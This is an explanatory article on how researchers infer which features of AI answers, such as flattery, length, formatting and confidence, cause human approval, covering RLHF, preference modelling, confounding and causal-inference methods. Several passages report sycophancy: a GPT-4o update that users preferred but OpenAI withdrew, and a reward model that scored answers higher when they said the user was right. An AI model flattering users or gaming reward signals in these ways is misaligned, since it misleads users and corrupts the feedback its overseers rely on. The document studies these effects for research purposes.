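# Which Features of AI Answers Cause Human Approval

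## How human approval of AI answers is recorded, and why its causes are hard to see

Approval is a person's recorded favourable response to an AI assistant's answer: a high rating, a vote for one answer over another, a thumbs-up, or a decision to return to the product. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta use these records to train the language models behind their chatbots, and public ranking sites use them to compare models. The people who give these responses, called raters here, include paid annotators following written instructions, study participants, and ordinary users, who may or may not press a feedback button.

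The record of a rater's approval rarely includes a reason. The rater may have liked an answer because it was correct, long, or neatly laid out, or because it agreed with them, but the recorded mark is the same in every case. These properties are features of the answer, which a writer can change only by changing the words. It is hard to tell which features cause approval and which only appear in the same answers as those that do.

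### Scores, choices, buttons and return visits

The simplest way to record approval is a score. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to rate single answers from 1 to 7 based on accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and their own subjective judgment. But two people who like an answer equally may give it different scores. For that reason, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, built their public ranking site on choices instead. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, it had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users.

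Paid annotators often record how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and an eight-point version with no option for a tie. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the winner. Winning means only that the annotator preferred that answer to the other one. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, since both may be wrong.

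Feedback buttons cost the company almost nothing, but few people press them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on roughly 0.1% of its messages, mostly in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing. Return visits can be recorded for all users, including those who never press a button. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly because people come back to a product they find useful. But a return visit is a response to the whole product, so it gives even less information than a heart about which answer caused the approval, let alone which feature of that answer.

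These forms of approval agree only loosely. Bansal and colleagues collected both scores and choices from people for 500 pairs of answers, then converted each pair of scores into the choice it implied. The implied choice matched the actual one in 40.6% of pairs. Most of the mismatches pair a tie in one format with a winner in the other, and only about 14% of pairs are outright reversals, though Bansal and colleagues present the result as a serious inconsistency. Raters also disagree within a single format. When making choices, a lone rater agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, under a rule that gives half credit when only one of the two judgments is a tie. Under the same rule, the two formats agree about 63% of the time, so much of the inconsistency may be ordinary disagreement between people.

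In one pair of answers that Bansal and colleagues examined closely, raters who compared the two side by side preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored each answer alone marked the dense one down for its density and for straying from the instructions. If that pattern is common, whether people appear to like dense answers depends on how they are asked.

### From choices to a trained model

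The standard way of turning approval into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that later work at OpenAI and elsewhere built on. They started with a language model that they had already taught to follow instructions, using example answers that people wrote. The rest went as follows:

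1. Collect choices. The model writes several answers to the same prompt and people say which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a second model, usually a modified language model, that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers adjust it until the answers people chose get higher numbers than the answers they rejected.
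3. Train the first model to score well. It writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

In the last step, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, so nobody has to read them. Whatever it has learned about the raters' tastes, sound or unsound, becomes the target. Ouyang and colleagues noted that these tastes were the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not "human values" in general.

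Training has since become more complicated. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the final model is shaped by the relative weights of several reward signals, which cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In the November 2026 revision of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one of several training stages, alongside training on problems with checkable answers, and notes that AI models now supply many of the preference labels. He adds that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

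The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. To fit the scores, developers look for the values that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between two scores matters: add ten to both and nothing changes, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Chiang and colleagues use the same formula to rank models, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. (Some rankings go further and apply style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the regression.)

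Studies in this field often report results as changes in odds. The odds that answer A beats answer B are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that it loses, and under Bradley–Terry they equal exp(r_A − r_B). If a feature multiplies the odds by 1.5, an answer that would have won 50% of its contests wins 60%, while one that would have won 90% wins about 93%. A 50% increase in the odds is therefore not a 50% increase in wins, and it raises the win rate more in a close contest than in a lopsided one.

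The formula reduces everything a rater cares about to one number. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation in which the score stands for whatever aspects of the answer the rater happened to be using. The formula also pools people who want different things. If 60 of 100 raters always prefer the short answer and 40 always prefer the long one, the fitted scores differ by about 0.4, which implies a mild preference for brevity that none of the raters holds. With a different hundred raters, the gap may change sign. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that the pooled score depends on who the developers sampled and how they combined the votes, so it isn't a neutral measure of "human preference".

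A reward model's score predicts human approval, but the prediction can be wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, gives a clear example. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored the twelfth version's answers above the old ones 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. But in a live test that randomly assigned users to versions, measured engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

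The form in which approval is recorded can also affect the finished product. Bansal and colleagues fitted one reward model to scores and another to choices, both collected from an AI model standing in for people, and used each to pick the best of 64 candidate answers. When human judges made choices, the choice-based model's picks improved the win rate against a fixed rival by 11.2 percentage points, and the score-based model's picks improved it by 5.3. When human judges gave scores, the improvements were nearly equal, at 4.3 points for the choice-based model and 5 for the score-based model.

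### Why a higher average does not identify a cause

Suppose that flattering answers get higher ratings on average. Did the flattery earn them? Statisticians make the question precise with potential outcomes, which Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, adapt to text. For any given answer, let Y(1) be the rating it would get with flattery and Y(0) the rating it would get without. The effect of flattery on that answer's rating is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over all the answers under study:

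$$\text{ATE} = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

A rater reads only the version of an answer that the model wrote, flattering or plain, so nobody observes how the other version would have been rated. Analysts therefore compare flattering answers with different answers that are plain. That comparison gives the right result only if the two groups would have received the same ratings without flattery.

Flattering answers also tend to be longer, so their higher ratings may come from length rather than flattery. Take 100 flattering answers, of which 80 are long, and 100 plain ones, of which 20 are long. Suppose raters give every long answer a 5 and every short answer a 4, regardless of flattery. The flattering answers will average 4.8 and the plain ones 4.2, a gap of 0.6, even though flattery has no effect on the ratings. If raters instead rewarded flattery and ignored length, long answers would average higher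 even though length had no effect. This mixing of one cause with another is called confounding, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

The standard solution is to assign the treatment at random. Feder and colleagues give the example of an online forum testing whether a female icon beside a post reduces the number of likes it receives. If users choose their own icons, those with different icons may also write about different topics or have different amounts of experience, and either could explain a gap in likes. Choosing each post's icon by coin flip evens out those differences. This works because the forum can change the icon without changing the post's text. Flattery is part of the text, so adding it also makes the answer longer and perhaps warmer. Randomizing whether raters see the flattering version therefore changes all of these features together, a problem called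 aliasing when the accompanying features haven't been measured.

Other confounders lie outside the answer altogether. *CharacterFlywheel* lists several that its developers met when they tried to learn from the thumbs-up button:

- Users tended to press it at the end of a conversation, which is also where thanks and good wishes cluster, so pleasantries looked better than they were.
- They tended to skip it when the model asked a clarifying question and press it when the final answer arrived, so a model fitted to the thumbs favoured wordy answers over useful questions.
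- Good feeling left over from earlier turns leaked into the prediction for the latest one.

Han and colleagues found something similar with hearts. Messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Their explanation is that people often leave a heart as a closing gesture. If so, the end of the conversation produces both the farewell and the heart, and a chatbot that said goodbye in the middle of a conversation would have no reason to expect the same reward. (A warm farewell might still win a few extra hearts; the doubled rate can't settle that either way.)

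### Predictors, causes and biases

There are three separate questions about a feature of an AI answer: whether it predicts approval, whether it causes approval, and whether it is a good reason to approve. People often mistake evidence on one of these questions for evidence on another.

Prediction is enough for some purposes. Han and colleagues built a model to predict hearts, and its average scores for ten versions of Meta's assistant had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version brought in live tests. That is very useful for deciding which version will get more hearts, and it hardly matters there whether "bye" causes hearts or only appears alongside them. It does matter when somebody changes the answers based on the prediction. If "bye" isn't a cause, adding it to answers won't bring more hearts, because adding the word doesn't add whatever used to come with it.

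The same caution applies to links between one form of approval and another. In Han and colleagues' data, users whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. The answers they loved may have brought them back, or people who take to chatbots may both give more hearts and keep using them longer.

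A feature can cause approval without being a good reason for it. Correctness should raise ratings, but flattery should not, because a compliment adds nothing to the answer to a tax question. Confidence is a good reason for approval when the answer deserves it, but a rater may also reward confidence in a wrong answer, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. Length can be a good or bad reason, since an extra paragraph might contain a step the reader was missing or might only repeat the first paragraph. A finding that raters prefer longer answers doesn't distinguish these cases. Calling a feature's effect a bias therefore takes a judgment about what the feature is worth in that setting, which statistics can't supply, as well as a causal estimate.

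*CharacterFlywheel* reports routine comparisons of chosen and rejected answers on length, formatting and emoji use. These comparisons find suspicious predictors of approval with little effort, but it is harder to know how to act on them. When emoji use kept climbing in training, the developers suspected the reward model and hid all emojis from it. The average count still rose, from 0.2 to 0.48 per answer over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, which further corrections to the reward model would not have fixed.

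Operators of public rankings need to know why voters prefer a model's answers, because readers use the rankings to choose a model. A reader has good reason to follow a ranking if a model rises because its answers are better, but one who wants correct code or sound medical information may do worse by following it if the model rises because of how its answers are laid out, even though every vote was honest.

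Research on sycophancy (agreeing with, validating or praising a user beyond what the facts or the work deserve) is largely about what causes users to approve of an answer. OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users in a live test preferred one version of GPT-4o and were more likely to return to it daily, although the company's own team for tone thought it felt off (OpenAI withdrew it within days of release). People may well reward flattery, but the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, so users' overall preference doesn't show how much of their approval was due to flattery.

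## What counts as a feature of an answer, and how features are found and measured

Two answers to the same question rarely have identical wording, so researchers who want to know what raters respond to must first reduce each answer to a few properties. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, call the rule for doing this the codebook function, g. It takes a text and returns a label or a number. For example, g(answer) might be 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't.

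Several functions can measure the same concept. To decide whether a biography describes a lawyer, an analyst might have someone read it, search it for the word "lawyer", or search for a longer list that includes "attorney", "JD" and "law school". These methods will classify some biographies differently. A finding that flattery raises ratings is therefore about flattery as measured by one particular function, and a second study that uses a different function may get a different number without either study being wrong.

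### Length, confidence, agreement and correctness

Length is the easy case. A program counts the words, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same result.

Confidence is harder to measure because it can lie in single words or in the tone of the whole answer. One g might count hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think", but it would count the "perhaps" in "There is perhaps no clearer case in medicine", which sounds certain. Another g might be a reader's rating of how sure the writer seems, which captures tone but depends on the reader.

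Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the user's beliefs as well as the answer. "Rent control reduces the supply of housing" agrees with some users and contradicts others. This violates an assumption stated in Imai and Nakamura's *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that the feature is a fixed function of the text. Their follow-up, *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025), states that under this assumption the feature cannot vary across respondents. If the user has stated an opinion, g can take the user's message as an input along with the answer. Otherwise, the researcher has to ask users what they believe and label each pair of user and answer. When the user and the question are held fixed, whether the answer agrees can change only if its wording changes.

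Correctness depends on facts outside the text. An answer that names the current prime minister becomes wrong when someone else takes office, even though its wording has not changed. A codebook function for correctness therefore needs an answer key, a calculator or an expert to check the answer.

### Discovering features from people's ratings

Someone who already suspects flattery can write a g for it. Finding features that nobody suspected takes a different method. Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, built one to learn what voters like in a candidate's biography:

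1. They collected 1,246 biographies of congressional candidates from Wikipedia and removed names and other identifying details.
2. They assigned biographies at random to 1,886 survey participants, who read up to four each and rated the candidates from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). This produced 5,303 ratings.
3. They divided the texts and ratings into a training half and a test half.
4. On the training half, they fitted a statistical model called the supervised Indian buffet process. It searches for yes-or-no features that help explain both which words a biography uses and how people rated it. Fong and Grimmer settled on ten features, partly by a numerical score and partly by judging which set made the most sense.
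5. They used the fitted model to detect those features in the test biographies, without looking at the test ratings. Then they estimated each feature's effect on those ratings by regression.

Fong and Grimmer avoided the more familiar topic models because these divide a text into shares that add up to 100%. Raising the share of one topic lowers another, so nobody can isolate the effect of one topic. In their model, a biography can have any combination of the ten features.

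The model returns each feature as a list of words, and people name it. One list included "military", "combat", "rank" and "medal". This feature raised ratings by 3.2 points (95% interval 1.3 to 5.1), and a second military feature raised them by 4.0 (1.5 to 6.5). Advanced degrees raised ratings by 2.4 points, while legal and political experience each lowered them by about 2.3, though the intervals for these three all come within half a point of zero. Some lists are hard to name, such as the one for the eighth feature, which includes "bronze", "Germany", "Yale" and "football".

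Random assignment doesn't make the biographies alike in other ways, so Fong and Grimmer had to make the strong assumption that a participant would respond identically to any two biographies with the same ten features. They also needed every combination of features to be possible. If every veteran in the collection were also a lawyer, for example, no analysis could separate the effects of the two features. They made such complete overlap less likely by giving each participant different biographies instead of reusing a handful.

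### Why discovery and estimation need separate data

Suppose an analyst reads a thousand rated answers, notices that the popular ones often thank the user, defines a "thanks" feature and tests it on the same thousand answers. The test can hardly fail, because the analyst chose the feature after seeing that it was common among the popular answers in that sample. This is overfitting, and the risk is greater with text because there are so many ways to define a feature and it is so easy to justify one afterwards. Egami and colleagues point out that analysts can overfit without intending to search for a favorable result.

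They also describe a less familiar problem, which is that the categories an analyst creates can depend on which people are treated. In their example, the text is what people write in response to a treatment. Persons 1 and 2 would write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not. Persons 3 and 4 would write about polarization if treated and about immigration if not. If random assignment puts persons 1 and 2 in the treatment group, the analyst sees only morals and immigration and creates two categories. If it puts persons 1 and 3 there, all four subjects appear and the analyst creates four. Each rerun of the experiment may therefore measure different things, so there is no single quantity that the estimates could match on average.

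To address this, Egami and colleagues turn the data split that Fong and Grimmer used into a general workflow. The analyst sets aside part of the data, half by default, as a test set and discovers g in the rest, the training set. The analyst then reads training texts to check that g captures what its name suggests, and revises g as often as necessary. Once g is final, the analyst applies it to the test set once, estimates the effects, and checks whether the labels still fit, but may not change them.

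The rule against going back can make a new experiment necessary. In one of their experiments, on attitudes to immigration, the researchers found that some of their category labels didn't fit the test responses. Relabelling would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they recruited 1,094 people for another experiment. Splitting also leaves less data for each stage, although that matters little for a ranking site with hundreds of thousands of votes.

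Splitting the sample does not remove confounding. Egami and colleagues also applied the workflow to complaints that US consumers had sent to a financial regulator, and found that complaints about mortgages were more likely to get a prompt response. But the complaints were not randomly assigned, and the researchers acknowledge that members of minorities may write about particular subjects and also receive slower responses for other reasons.

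### Sparse autoencoders and preference data

For AI answers, researchers now often look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that re-describes a long list of numbers using a few items from a learned vocabulary. The list of numbers usually comes from a language model, which represents a text internally as hundreds or thousands of values, none of which means much by itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, write the procedure in two lines:

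$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here x is the original list. The first line computes a score for every feature in the vocabulary, keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero. The second line approximates x from the remaining scores. Training adjusts the two matrices W and the offset b to make this approximation as close to x as possible. Because only K features are available for each text, the network approximates x best when each feature captures a pattern that recurs across many texts, and people can often name such patterns.

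Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, applied this to pairs of answers. They converted each answer into 1,536 numbers, subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's, and trained an autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder learned 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. A feature's score was positive if answer A had more of the feature and negative if answer B did. For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs with high scores and described how the answers differed. A regression then related each feature to the raters' choices, holding the difference in length constant.

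The seven datasets came from quite different places:

- LMArena holds votes from the public ranking site formerly called Chatbot Arena.
- HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of choices about helpful and harmless answers.
- PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values.
- The Reddit data use upvotes on comments that people wrote.
- PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety.
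- Tulu 3 is a mixture assembled for training models.

The table shows some of the features and how much each changed an answer's predicted win rate.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19% | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7% | 24% |
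| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits criticism | +12% | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| Reddit | Replies with a joke instead of advice | +3% | 11% |

A dataset can show preferences only for features that differ between its paired answers. If both answers in every pair flatter the user equally, no number of votes can show whether people prefer flattery. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and the answers differ in tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so its answers differ more in subject matter.

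Each autoencoder learned its own set of features, so the features can't be compared directly across datasets. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues had one language model label 10,000 pairs from each, using the same feature descriptions. Flippant jokes made people more likely to prefer an answer on LMArena and Reddit but less likely to on HH-RLHF.

Movva and colleagues tested how well their features predicted which answer people preferred, measured as the chance of ranking a winning answer above a losing one, where guessing scores 0.5. The features scored 0.672 on average and a full reward model scored 0.766, so a handful of features captured about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The share was 93% on LMArena and only 30% on HH-RLHF. They also compared the features with the reasons Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. A language model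 judged that 60% of the reasons matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The judge was therefore fairly lenient, but the gap is large. Three outside researchers rated all 47 of the features they examined as interpretable and 41 as helpful. Retraining with a different random seed produced closely matching features.

The check I would weigh most heavily concerns the descriptions themselves.

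Movva and colleagues tested the feature descriptions by having a second language model label 300 pairs using only a feature's description, then correlating its labels with the autoencoder's scores. The correlation averaged 0.33, and in a typical dataset it was statistically significant for about 20 of the 32 features. A description such as "emphasizes sustainability" is therefore a rough guide to what the feature detects, and the researchers recommend reading the underlying examples before relying on it.

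The autoencoder isn't trained on the votes, so they can't shape its features as ratings shaped Fong and Grimmer's. Picking out the largest of many effects still tends to exaggerate them unless new data confirm them. The effects are also associations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features cause anyone's choice. For example, hostility to the environment is unlikely to explain the 34-point penalty for sustainability, because three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that the answers had raised sustainability where it wasn't relevant.

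The method also misses some features because g's input is limited. The autoencoder's input included the answers but not the users' messages, so it could detect "You're right" but not implicit agreement with an opinion in the prompt. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numerical representation was unlikely to encode correctness.

Other researchers put autoencoders inside reward models. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of the features, so anyone can look up how much a feature such as "ethical considerations" adds. A 2024 forum post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that adding a statement that the user was right and the assistant was wrong raised one reward model's score, even when the original answer was correct. Switching off the related features removed part of the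 gain. This is causal evidence about a small reward model, which may score answers by cruder rules than the raters it was trained to imitate.

### When a language model does the labelling

After researchers name a feature, thousands of answers have to be labeled for it, and language models now do much of this work. For example, Sharma and colleagues used one to label answers in their 2023 study of sycophancy. The labels contain mistakes, and how much they distort the results depends on which answers are mislabeled.

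If mistakes are unrelated to anything else that affects ratings, they only make an effect look smaller. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, worked out by how much. Let ε₀ be the share of answers labelled flattering that are really plain, and ε₁ the share labelled plain that are really flattering. If flattery has the same effect τ on every answer and the error rates are constant, the measured effect is

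$$\tau(1 - \varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_1)$$

With both rates at 10%, a true effect of 0.5 points appears as 0.4. This holds only if the analyst adjusts for everything else in the text that sways the reader. Pryzant and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large without that adjustment.

The same error rates can also make a feature appear to affect ratings when it doesn't. Suppose raters give 500 long answers a 5 and 500 short answers a 4, regardless of flattery, and half of each group is flattering. The labelling model tends to mistake length for flattery, so it marks 50 long, plain answers as flattering and 50 short, flattering answers as plain. Its labels are 90% accurate, but the 500 answers it labels flattering include 300 long ones and average 4.6, while the other 500 include 200 long ones and average 4.4. Flattery therefore appears to add 0.2 points. Adjusting for length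 would remove the error in this example, but a model may just as easily mistake warmth for flattery, and few datasets measure warmth.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, give the general form of the problem. A regression chooses its coefficients to make the average of some expression ψ equal zero. Using the model's label X̌ in place of the true label X* shifts that average by

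$$E\big[(\check{X} - X^*)\{\psi(Y,1,W) - \psi(Y,0,W)\}\big]$$

where Y is the rating and W stands for other measured variables. Correctly labelled answers contribute nothing, since the first bracket is zero for them. Each mislabelled answer contributes an amount that depends on its rating, and nothing guarantees that these amounts cancel out, even at accuracies above 90%.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this changes a study's conclusion. They had 18 language models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology, and approached 70% when the result was close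 to the significance threshold. Newer models should do better, but accuracy explained little of the variation in risk, and prompt wording explained less than 1%. Even so, a dishonest analyst could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts.

The usual remedy is to have people label a random sample of the answers too. The analyst uses the sample to estimate how the model's mistakes distort the result, then corrects the estimate from the full set. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced one such method, design-based supervised learning, and tested it on 18 tasks. It requires correct human labels but no assumptions about the model's errors. Such corrections can leave a lot of uncertainty. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, they brought false positives down to the intended rate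 but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that precision also depends on whether analysts keep the model's probabilities for each label or only its top choice.

It isn't obvious whose labels for flattery should count as right. Egami and Shin's method doesn't need a trusted set of labels, because it combines three or more imperfect labellers. It assumes that the labellers' mistakes are independent once the analyst accounts for the true label and measured properties of the text. Language models that all mistake warmth for flattery would violate this assumption, unless the measured properties capture warmth.

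### The feature as coded and the feature as perceived

Even a label that describes the text perfectly may not match what the rater perceives. One person reads "Great question!" as flattery and another reads it as ordinary politeness. Pryzant and colleagues distinguish the property a writer intends, the property a reader perceives, and the label a classifier assigns. The perceived property matters because readers respond to what they perceive.

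Researchers could ask raters whether an answer seemed flattering and compare the ratings of those who said yes and no. But a suspicious person may be quicker to see flattery and also give lower ratings to everything. Imai and Nakamura address this with an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the cause of interest and affects the outcome only by doing so. Their instrument for perceived flattery is coded flattery. They randomly assign the texts and use their main estimator to adjust for the texts' other features, so a reader's suspicious nature has no connection with whether the text contains flattery. The effect of perceiving flattery is then a ratio:

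$$\frac{\text{change in average rating due to coded flattery}}{\text{change in the share of raters who perceive flattery}}$$

If coded flattery raises ratings by 0.3 points and raises the share of raters who perceive flattery by 60 percentage points, the estimated effect of perceived flattery on ratings is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 points. This estimate applies only to raters who perceive flattery when it is there and wouldn't otherwise.

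The calculation assumes that adding flattery never makes anyone less likely to perceive it. This seems safe for flattery but less so for confidence, since some readers may take very emphatic wording as a sign of bluster. Raters also have to report what they perceived. Imai and Nakamura suggest asking them after they rate the answer, because asking before draws their attention to flattery. But raters who liked the answer may then be reluctant to call it flattering.

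The exclusion assumption is much harder to accept. It requires coded flattery to affect the rating only through the rater's perception of it. Imai and Nakamura themselves doubt that this always holds, because a feature can influence people who don't notice it. The assumption is especially doubtful for flattery, because a compliment may work best on someone who takes it as a fair assessment. Suppose flattery adds 0.3 points to every rater's score, whether or not the rater notices it. The ratio is still 0.5, and the whole effect is wrongly attributed to perception. The 0.3-point effect of the coded feature doesn't depend on the exclusion assumption, and it is more useful to a developer, who can change an answer's words but not how each reader interprets them.

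## What the effect of a feature is, and what must be assumed to estimate it

Even when everyone agrees on which answers are flattering, "the effect of flattery" can mean two things. The natural effect is the change in ratings when answers flatter the way they usually do, including any extra length and warmth that normally accompany flattery. The isolated effect is the change in ratings when flattery is added or removed while the mix of other features stays the same.

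### Natural and isolated effects

Write Z = 1 for a flattering answer and Z = 0 for a plain one, and let B stand for everything else in the answer that influences its rating. Y(z, b) is the rating a person would give to an answer with flattery z and other features b. In this notation, the natural effect that Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, define is

$$\tau_{\text{natural}} = \sum_b E[Y(1,b)]\,P(b \mid Z=1) \;-\; \sum_b E[Y(0,b)]\,P(b \mid Z=0)$$

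The first sum averages over the other features that flattering answers have, and the second over those that plain answers have. The isolated effect, which Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define, uses one mix of other features, P*, on both sides:

$$\tau_{\text{isolated}} = \sum_b \big(E[Y(1,b)] - E[Y(0,b)]\big)\,P^*(b)$$

Suppose raters give every answer 3 points, plus 0.5 if it flatters and 1.0 if it is long, and that 80% of flattering answers are long but 30% of non-flattering ones are. Flattering answers average 3 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 4.3, and non-flattering ones average 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. If raters received their answers at random, the raw gap of 1.0 is the natural effect. The isolated effect is 0.5, because flattery adds that much at any length. The other 0.5 comes from length, because long answers earn an extra point and are 50 percentage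 points more common among flattering answers.

The choice of P* makes no difference here, since flattery adds the same amount to every answer. It matters as soon as the effect varies. Suppose a compliment does a lot for a short answer and gets lost in a long one, so that average ratings look like this:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Flattering | 3.8 | 4.2 |

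Flattery now adds 0.8 to short answers and 0.2 to long ones. Its isolated effect is 0.62 if 30% of answers are long, 0.50 if half are, and 0.32 if 80% are.

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Thirty percent of plain answers are long, so adding compliments to plain answers would raise their ratings by 0.62 on average. Eighty percent of flattering answers are long, so removing the compliments from those answers would lower their ratings by 0.32 on average. A company deciding whether to remove flattery from its chatbot needs the 0.32 figure. If it used 0.62, it would estimate the drop in ratings at nearly twice its true size.

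It isn't obvious whether a researcher should estimate natural or isolated effects. In *Text-Transport*, Lin and colleagues argue for natural effects because some features rarely occur apart. Optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, so it is hard to say what the effect of optimism without positive emotion would describe. Their 2025 paper argues for isolated effects with an example about machine-written text. If texts with factual errors also tend to use inflammatory language, the natural effect of the errors includes some of the effect of the language, so it doesn't show which of the two needs fixing.

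The natural effect of flattery predicts how much approval a model's flattering answers will get better than the isolated effect does, as long as the model keeps flattering in the same way. But a natural effect is specific to the collection of texts it came from. If a developer teaches the model to limit its compliments to five words, the length that used to accompany them disappears, and so does half of the natural effect in the first example. People who ask whether flattery itself wins approval are asking about the isolated effect.

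### Why assigning texts at random is not enough

Political scientists often show randomly chosen readers one of two messages and credit any difference in response to the feature that interests them. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), argue that this credit needs a further assumption. Applied to flattery, their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can change a feature directly. A researcher can only change the text, and a change of text may alter other features too.
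2. Readers respond to the feature under study and to other features of the text. The researcher chooses the codebook function g that detects flattery. Some other function h, which the researcher doesn't know, picks out everything else that matters.
3. Random assignment makes the people who read flattering texts comparable to the people who read plain ones. It does nothing to make the texts comparable.
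4. The difference in average ratings therefore compares flattery plus its usual companions with plainness plus its own.
5. That difference equals the isolated effect if flattery is unrelated to the other features across the texts, or if the other features have no effect on ratings. Otherwise it is wrong, barring a coincidence in which the errors cancel.

They illustrate the last step with invented numbers about campaign advertisements. Making an advertisement negative lowers turnout by 5 percentage points if it avoids policy and by 11 if it discusses policy. Half of the advertisements discuss policy, so the average effect of negativity is a drop of 8 points. But discussing policy itself raises turnout, and only a quarter of the negative advertisements do so, compared with two thirds of the rest. A researcher who assigns the advertisements to voters at random and compares the negative ones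 with the rest will therefore find a drop of 10.7 points instead of 8, and adding more voters will not correct the error.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Fong and Grimmer concede nobody can test. The premise is that some limited set of features accounts for how people respond on average. They need it because flattery can't be unrelated to every conceivable feature. For example, flipping the label "flattering" for 20% of the flattering texts and 20% of the plain ones technically creates another feature of the text, which is correlated with flattery and will appear to affect ratings. A researcher therefore has to commit to a list of features that could plausibly affect readers' responses and are distinct from the one under study.

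The problem is common in published work. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles that used text as a treatment, published in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. Of the 29 survey experiments among them, 66% were open to aliasing and 97% used a single text for each condition. In one experiment, the message that appealed to readers' ethnic identity also urged them to vote and reminded them when the election was, while the comparison message asked readers to recycle. Any difference in turnout could come from the identity appeal or from only one group being asked to vote.

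Even when the two texts differ only in flattery, an experiment with one text per condition measures the effect of flattery in just that one answer, with its particular length, subject and tone. Extending the result to other answers requires assuming no interaction, meaning that flattery has the same effect whatever the answer's other features. In the table above, an experimenter who used a short answer would report an effect of 0.8, and one who used a long answer would report 0.2.

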